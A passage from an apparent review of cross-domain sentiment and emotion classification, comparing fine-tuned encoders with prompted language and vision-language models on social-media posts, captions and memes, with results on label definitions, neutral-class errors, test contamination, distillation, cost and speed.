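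More flexible networks need more data and don't always perform better. Schifanella and colleagues also trained a neural network on words and pictures together. It scored 77.8% on the same Instagram posts, 9 points below the simpler model, partly because it was given only single words to keep it from memorising its small training set.

The weights can also vary from post to post. The classifier that Hazman and colleagues used computes two shares for each meme, $s_{\text{image}}$ and $s_{\text{text}}$, which add up to one. It multiplies the picture's vector by $1+s_{\text{image}}$ and the text's by $1+s_{\text{text}}$. Since both factors lie between 1 and 2, the network can emphasise one source for a particular meme but cannot remove the other at this step.

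Nobody has clearly shown which method works best on memes. The 2020 organisers' model had a macro F1 of 0.18 from the picture, 0.20 from the text and 0.21 from a weighted average of the two. Gupta, Gupta and Sinha (2020), in *DSC IIT-ISM at SemEval-2020 Task 8*, tried several ways of combining picture and text and reached 0.357, almost the same as the competition's best score. Swamy, Laddha and colleagues (2020), in *NIT-Agartala-NLP-Team at SemEval-2020 Task 8*, found that features from pretrained image networks sometimes made their results worse.

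Bucur and colleagues compared classifiers that used text, pictures or both on the 2022 validation memes. The weighted F1 scores were 0.513, 0.514 and 0.518, respectively, while always answering "neutral" would score 0.512. Differences this small are weak evidence about whether classifiers need both the text and the picture, because none of them had learned much about sentiment.

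## Do large language models and vision-language models remove the problem?

Large language models avoid most of the performance drop caused by training on the wrong kind of text, but not the drop caused by different labelling rules. In 2026 tests on social-media text, the best models, given only instructions, scored about as well as encoders fine-tuned on the target dataset and much better than encoders fine-tuned on a different one. They still make errors on classes that annotators defined unusually, and weaker models often mislabel neutral texts. There is less evidence on photographs and captions, and sentiment results for memes are hard to find.

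### How a prompted model classifies a post

A large language model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, and further training makes it follow instructions. In zero-shot classification, a user gives the model a post with a prompt such as "Is the sentiment of this post positive, neutral or negative? Answer with one word". Few-shot classification adds a few labelled posts to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as words, so it can process a photograph, its overlaid text and its caption together.

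The model can write out its answer, or a program can compare the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. If $\ell_c$ is the word for class $c$, then:

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{p(\ell_c\mid \text{instruction},x)}{\sum_k p(\ell_k\mid \text{instruction},x)}$$

If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.30, "neutral" 0.15 and "negative" 0.05, dividing each by their sum gives class probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Decision models take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer. Several of these models came out in September and October 2026.

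A prompted model has no single source domain. Its training text probably includes reviews, tweets, forum posts and news, so it has processed much of the slang that a movie-review model lacks. The usual transfer loss is undefined because the model wasn't trained on sentiment labels from one source. The nearest equivalent is the performance gap between the prompted model and one fine-tuned on the target posts.

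Concept shift can still cause errors. A fine-tuned model learns what "neutral" means from the annotators' labels, while a prompted model has only the prompt and the word's usual meaning. If the annotators followed a special rule that the prompt leaves out, the prompted model will keep breaking it.

### Results on social-media text

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (November 2026) is the most careful recent comparison. It covers ten collections of tweets, Reddit posts, Facebook posts and online comments in five languages. The systems labelled each text as joy, sadness, anger or fear, so the study tests emotion rather than sentiment and has no neutral class. It compared prompted systems with two multilingual encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO. The prompted systems were GPT-6 Luna (an OpenAI language model), Qwen3.5-2B (a small open model), and decision models including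 Jev and OpenAI Decisions. XLM-EMO's training data included two of the collections, so its results cover only the other eight.

| System | Labelled data used for fine-tuning | Macro F1, 10 datasets | Macro F1, 8 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | None | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| OpenAI Decisions | None | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 0.706 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | None | 0.571 | 0.533 |
| tabularisai | The target dataset | 0.717 | 0.694 |
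| tabularisai | Another dataset | 0.553 | 0.536 |
| XLM-EMO | The target dataset | – | 0.690 |
| XLM-EMO | Another dataset | – | 0.596 |
| XLM-EMO, as published | None added | – | 0.616 |

The three leading prompted systems score about one point (0.01) below the encoders fine-tuned on the target dataset. The encoders lose 16 and 9.5 points when they are fine-tuned on another dataset. Using Jev instead would recover about 95% of the first loss and 88% of the second. XLM-EMO did worse after fine-tuning on the wrong dataset than with no further fine-tuning.

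Results on individual datasets differ widely from the average. On GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts with almost 25,000 training texts, the leading prompted systems scored 17 to 22 points below the fine-tuned encoders. On BRIGHTER, a German collection with 1,388 training texts, they scored 13 to 16 points above the encoders. For a dataset outside the study, the researchers estimate that Jev could score anywhere from 22 points below a fine-tuned encoder to 20 points above it. Someone with a new set of posts therefore has reason to test both.

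Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, tested three-class sentiment on sentences from Nepali tweets, almost all by politicians. Claude Opus 5.5 had a macro F1 of 0.896 without training examples, Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.891 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.882. The best encoder, fine-tuned on 2,235 labelled sentences, reached 0.877, and its difference from Claude was not statistically significant. Claude's lead was much larger on a five-point scale (0.838 against at most 0.734 for the encoders), because the training data included few strongly positive or negative sentences and a prompted model doesn't need examples of a rare class to predict it.

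Smaller and older models still trail fine-tuned encoders. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) classified Turkish shop reviews as positive, neutral or negative. An encoder fine-tuned on about 5,100 of the reviews was 83.7% accurate, and Qwen3:32B, the best prompted model that answered every item, was 77.3% accurate. The study tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't contradict the results for GPT-6 Luna or Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers also removed common words from the reviews, which may have hurt the prompted models more than the encoder, which was trained on the shortened text.

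In a broader test, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* compared Jev with published methods on 46 English test sets, ranging from medical abstracts to hate speech. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of them, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had trained on the task's own labels. On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the published score.

These gaps were larger a few years ago. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, given only instructions, labelled 68.3% of the SemEval tweets correctly, 18 points more than their T5 model trained on Amazon reviews. On Amazon reviews, the domain T5 was trained on, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 5 points less accurate. Making the fine-tuned model larger didn't help much, since a T5 with about 3 billion parameters, trained on the same reviews, labelled only 50.9% of the tweets correctly.

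In 2024, Zhang's group compared large and small models on 26 datasets covering 13 sentiment tasks. According to Gosai and colleagues' summary, large models did adequately on simple sentiment classification, fell behind on more complex tasks, and did better than small models when labelled examples were few. The 2026 results on tweets suggest that the best models have since closed most of the gap on simple classification.

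### Labels that need a rule

The GoEmotions results suggest that a label's definition can cause errors. The dataset's "joy" class combines many finer positive emotions. Of the 2,034 posts in this class, Jev labelled 306 as anger and 169 as sadness, while a fine-tuned encoder labelled 126 as anger and 40 as sadness. The encoder could learn from thousands of examples which posts the dataset counts as joy. The researchers think this probably explains the difference, but they can't separate it from the effect of the large training set.

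*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* examined the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short and attributed 18 of the shortfalls mainly to annotation rules that the label's name doesn't reveal. In one collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. The neutral class in EZ-STANCE, a dataset that records whether a tweet supports or opposes something, caused a similar problem. Jev's macro F1 on EZ-STANCE was 60.7, compared with 81.2 for the published method.

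If this explanation is right, adding the missing rules to the prompt should help, and it did, but only by 2.5 points. A wider search for better questions raised scores by 14.4 points on average. The search program rewrote the questions in many ways and used the answers as features for a small logistic regression. For sentiment, two hypothetical questions are "Does the writer express any opinion?" and "Is the described event pleasant?" With 500 training labels plus a validation set, this approach closed a median of 72% of the gap to the published methods. A search cost a median of $1.66, excluding the labels.

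### Too few neutral labels

In Karakaş and Şimşek's study, nearly all of the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models came from neutral reviews. The best fine-tuned encoder found 61% of them, compared with 31% for Qwen3:32B and 16% for Llama 3.1:8B. When the researchers removed the neutral reviews, Qwen3:32B was 90.8% accurate and the encoder 90.4%, so a test with only positive and negative reviews would not have shown the gap.

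These errors can distort a count. Llama 3.1:8B labelled 70% of the 288 neutral reviews positive, or about 202. The test set contained roughly 500 truly positive reviews, so this error alone would add about 40% to the positive total. A prompt that lists typical neutral texts, such as plain announcements and balanced opinions, might reduce such errors, but the study tested only one prompt.

A model can also use "neutral" too often, and people disagree about how often the label applies. Baral and colleagues gave two annotators the same instructions. Among the sentences that both could judge, the first annotator called 30% neutral and the second 45%. Of the 1,934 sentences that the first called positive, the second called 906 neutral. Only 2.4% of sentences were called positive by one annotator and negative by the other.

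The two annotators gave the same three-class label to 65.5% of the sentences, so a model that copied the first annotator perfectly would be 65.5% accurate against the second. No prompt can make a model match both annotators on the rest. The benchmark keeps only sentences whose polarity both annotators agreed on, so Claude's score of 0.896 is weak evidence of how well it classifies borderline posts, and scores on ordinary tweets would be lower.

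### Wording, examples and definitions

Prompt wording now matters little for the best models but a lot for small ones. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* tested four versions of the question, each listing the emotions in a different order. Macro F1 typically varied by about one point for the three leading systems and by seven for Qwen3.5-2B. On one test set of 163 texts, Qwen3.5-2B's scores with the best and worst versions of the question were 31 points apart. It also chose the first emotion on the list about 36% of the time, where an unbiased model would average 25%. Changing the order from post to post would spread this bias evenly across the emotions.

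The language of the instructions had a similar effect. The main tests used Italian instructions for all five languages. Writing the instructions in the language of the post instead changed the leading systems' scores by less than a point but raised Qwen3.5-2B's score by six points. Some models also fail to give a usable answer. GPT-OSS:20B, for example, wrote long explanations without a final label for 148 of Karakaş and Şimşek's 1,274 reviews.

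A small model may separate the classes better than its written answers suggest. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) recorded the difference between the log-probabilities that two small Qwen2.5 models gave to "positive" and "negative". They then trained logistic regression classifiers on either movie sentences or tweets, using this difference and measurements of emotion inside the network as inputs. These classifiers were more accurate on Amazon reviews than the models' own answers. Versions that used only the log-probability difference often did about as well. With one input, logistic regression can only move the threshold, so much of the original error probably came from a badly placed threshold.

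Adding labelled examples to the prompt doesn't reliably help when they come from another domain. A study of climate reporting offers a parallel. In *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) sorted texts into four topics, such as governance and risk management. They gave eleven language models labelled examples from company reports and tested them on other reports and on short example disclosures. They also fine-tuned four of the models with low-rank adapters. The average gains in macro F1 were as follows.

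| What the researchers added | Gain on company reports (points) | Gain on short disclosures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight random examples | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Examples that shared the most words with the text | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 14.1 | 3.7 |

Similar examples in the prompt helped most when they came from the same kind of document, and hardly helped otherwise. The same could easily happen with sentiment. For a caption about a beach, the most similar movie review may be of a film set on a beach, and its label is irrelevant to the caption. If labelled posts are unavailable, a few varied examples are probably safer than similar reviews.

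Written definitions of the topics gave the largest average gain on the short disclosures. Scores on these disclosures were highest with a medium-length definition and fell when Li and colleagues expanded it to 27 criteria. The gain may overstate the benefit of definitions, because the disclosures came from the same organisation as the definitions and were worded similarly. For sentiment, the lesson is to define "neutral" briefly and in terms that fit posts rather than reviews.

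Earlier results on tweets were also mixed. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, adding Amazon examples to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on tweets from 68.3% to 65.3%, and adding tweet examples lowered it to 66.8%. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, improved from 66.9% to 68.9% with Amazon examples but fell to 65.1% with tweet examples.

### Captions, photographs and memes

The best recent evidence on captions comes from *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026). Writers supplied posts that combined text and a picture, mostly from Facebook and Instagram, and labeled the emotions they had meant to express. Three readers per post then tried to identify those emotions. The researchers fine-tuned a CLIP-based classifier on 5,760 posts and compared it with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model that received only instructions.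 All scores are macro F1 over six emotions on the remaining 1,440 posts.

| Who or what judged the posts | Text only | Picture only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP with pictures shuffled between posts | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, instructions only | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| One reader | – | – | 0.47 |
| Majority of three readers | – | – | 0.48 |

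The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of labelled posts but had an advantage of only 0.02. People did no better than the models, so the low scores seem to reflect how little some posts reveal about their writers' feelings. The pictures added almost nothing to the text, and replacing them with random ones made hardly any difference. Bagdon and colleagues did not test a model trained on reviews, so their results don't show how much performance drops when such a model is applied to captions. All the posts were emotional, so the results don't cover neutral ones either.

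For photographs alone, a vision-language model's own labels can be less accurate than those of an encoder that classifies the model's descriptions, as da Silva and colleagues found with GPT-4o mini. The encoder had an advantage because fine-tuning taught it how the workers used the labels. The researchers also chose the most effective of several prompts for each task, so an untested prompt might produce worse results.

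Vision-language models probably have an advantage on memes because they can read the overlaid text without separate software and may know what a popular template means from web pages that explain it. The Memotion datasets are poorly suited to testing this because their labels are unreliable. A fair test would need new memes and clear instructions to annotators.

### Test sets in the training data

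A model may have seen the test items before, which is called contamination. SST-2, IMDb and the SemEval tweets have been public for years, often with their labels. If a model has memorised the labels of a share $m$ of the test items and is right on a share $a$ of the others, its measured accuracy is

$$m+(1-m)\,a$$

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, memorising 5% of the test labels would raise its measured accuracy to 81%. That one-point increase is as large as the average gap between prompted and fine-tuned models in the emotion study. The study couldn't rule out contamination, so the true gap may be larger.

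Contamination also makes it hard to tell which datasets count as a new domain. Yuan and colleagues argue that only material published after a model's training data was collected can confidently be treated as new. New labels on older posts are a partial substitute, because a model can't have memorised labels that didn't exist when it was trained. Baral and colleagues used new labels, and the best language models still matched the fine-tuned encoders, so contamination is unlikely to explain all of the recent success.

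### Using a large model to train a small one

A large model can label posts that a small encoder then learns from, a method known as distillation. The encoder can train on the large model's chosen labels or on its full set of probabilities. If $q_c(x)$ is the large model's probability for class $c$ and $p_c(x)$ is the small model's, the training loss for a post is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_c q_c(x)\log p_c(x)$$

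The loss is lowest when the small model's probabilities match the large model's. Suppose the large model gives the caption "well, we made it" 55% for positive, 35% for neutral and 10% for negative. Training the small model on these probabilities, rather than on a single label, preserves information about the caption's ambiguity.

Strands Decider 2B, a recent example, was trained partly on the outputs of Qwen3.5-4B, a model twice its size. In the emotion study, it matched the larger model's macro F1 and was about three times as fast. It scored almost 10 points higher than Qwen3.5-2B, a general model of the same size built from the same starting point. The study didn't include a version trained without the larger model's outputs, so distillation may not explain all of that gain.

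A large model can also write training posts instead of labelling real ones, but this may work less well. The tabularisai encoder, trained on posts written by language models, had a macro F1 of 0.50 on the eight datasets it shared with XLM-EMO. XLM-EMO, whose training included human-labelled posts, scored 0.62. The two encoders also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the synthetic posts caused the lower score.

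The small model will copy the large one's systematic mistakes, such as labelling ordinary posts as hate, as LLaMA-3 did with many posts in the experiments by Shubeli and colleagues. A few hundred hand-labelled posts are still needed to detect such errors and to check whether the small model is good enough.

### Cost and speed

Prompting has become cheap for short posts. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* estimates about $0.02 per 1,000 requests for Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna, although the researchers could not verify two of the three prices. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* gives a median of $0.05 per 1,000 items for Jev on the paper's more varied tasks. At these prices, classifying a million posts would cost roughly $20 to $50.

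Hand labelling can easily cost more than the requests. At $20 an hour and 200 posts an hour, labelling 500 posts costs $50, as much as 2.5 million requests at the lower price. For a single study, saving money on requests is therefore a weak reason to fine-tune a small model.

Speed varies more than price. The table shows the median time per post in the emotion study and how long a million posts would take at that rate, sent one after another.

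| System | Where it runs | Median time per post (seconds) | Time for a million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Provider's servers | 1.107 | 12.8 days |
| OpenAI Decisions | Provider's servers | 0.229 | 2.7 days |
| Jev | Provider's servers | 0.220 | 2.5 days |
| Qwen3.5-2B | User's graphics processor | 0.146 | 1.7 days |
| Strands Decider 2B | User's graphics processor | 0.065 | 18 hours |

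Sending many posts at once shortens all of these times. OpenAI Decisions runs on GPT-6 Luna and was equally accurate, so a user who needs only labels gains little from the slower service.

The study doesn't give times for its encoders, but they should be faster still. Both are built on XLM-R base, a network with about 278 million parameters, most of them in word vectors that the program only looks up. So it does less than a tenth as much arithmetic per word fragment as a two-billion-parameter model. A small encoder makes the most sense for a constant stream of posts, or when private posts can't leave an organisation's computers.

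A small model also stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas companies can update a hosted model without changing its name, as the researchers warn about services such as "jev-latest". Someone tracking sentiment from month to month could mistake a new version of the model for a change in public opinion. Running each version on the same few hundred labelled posts would show how the versions differ.
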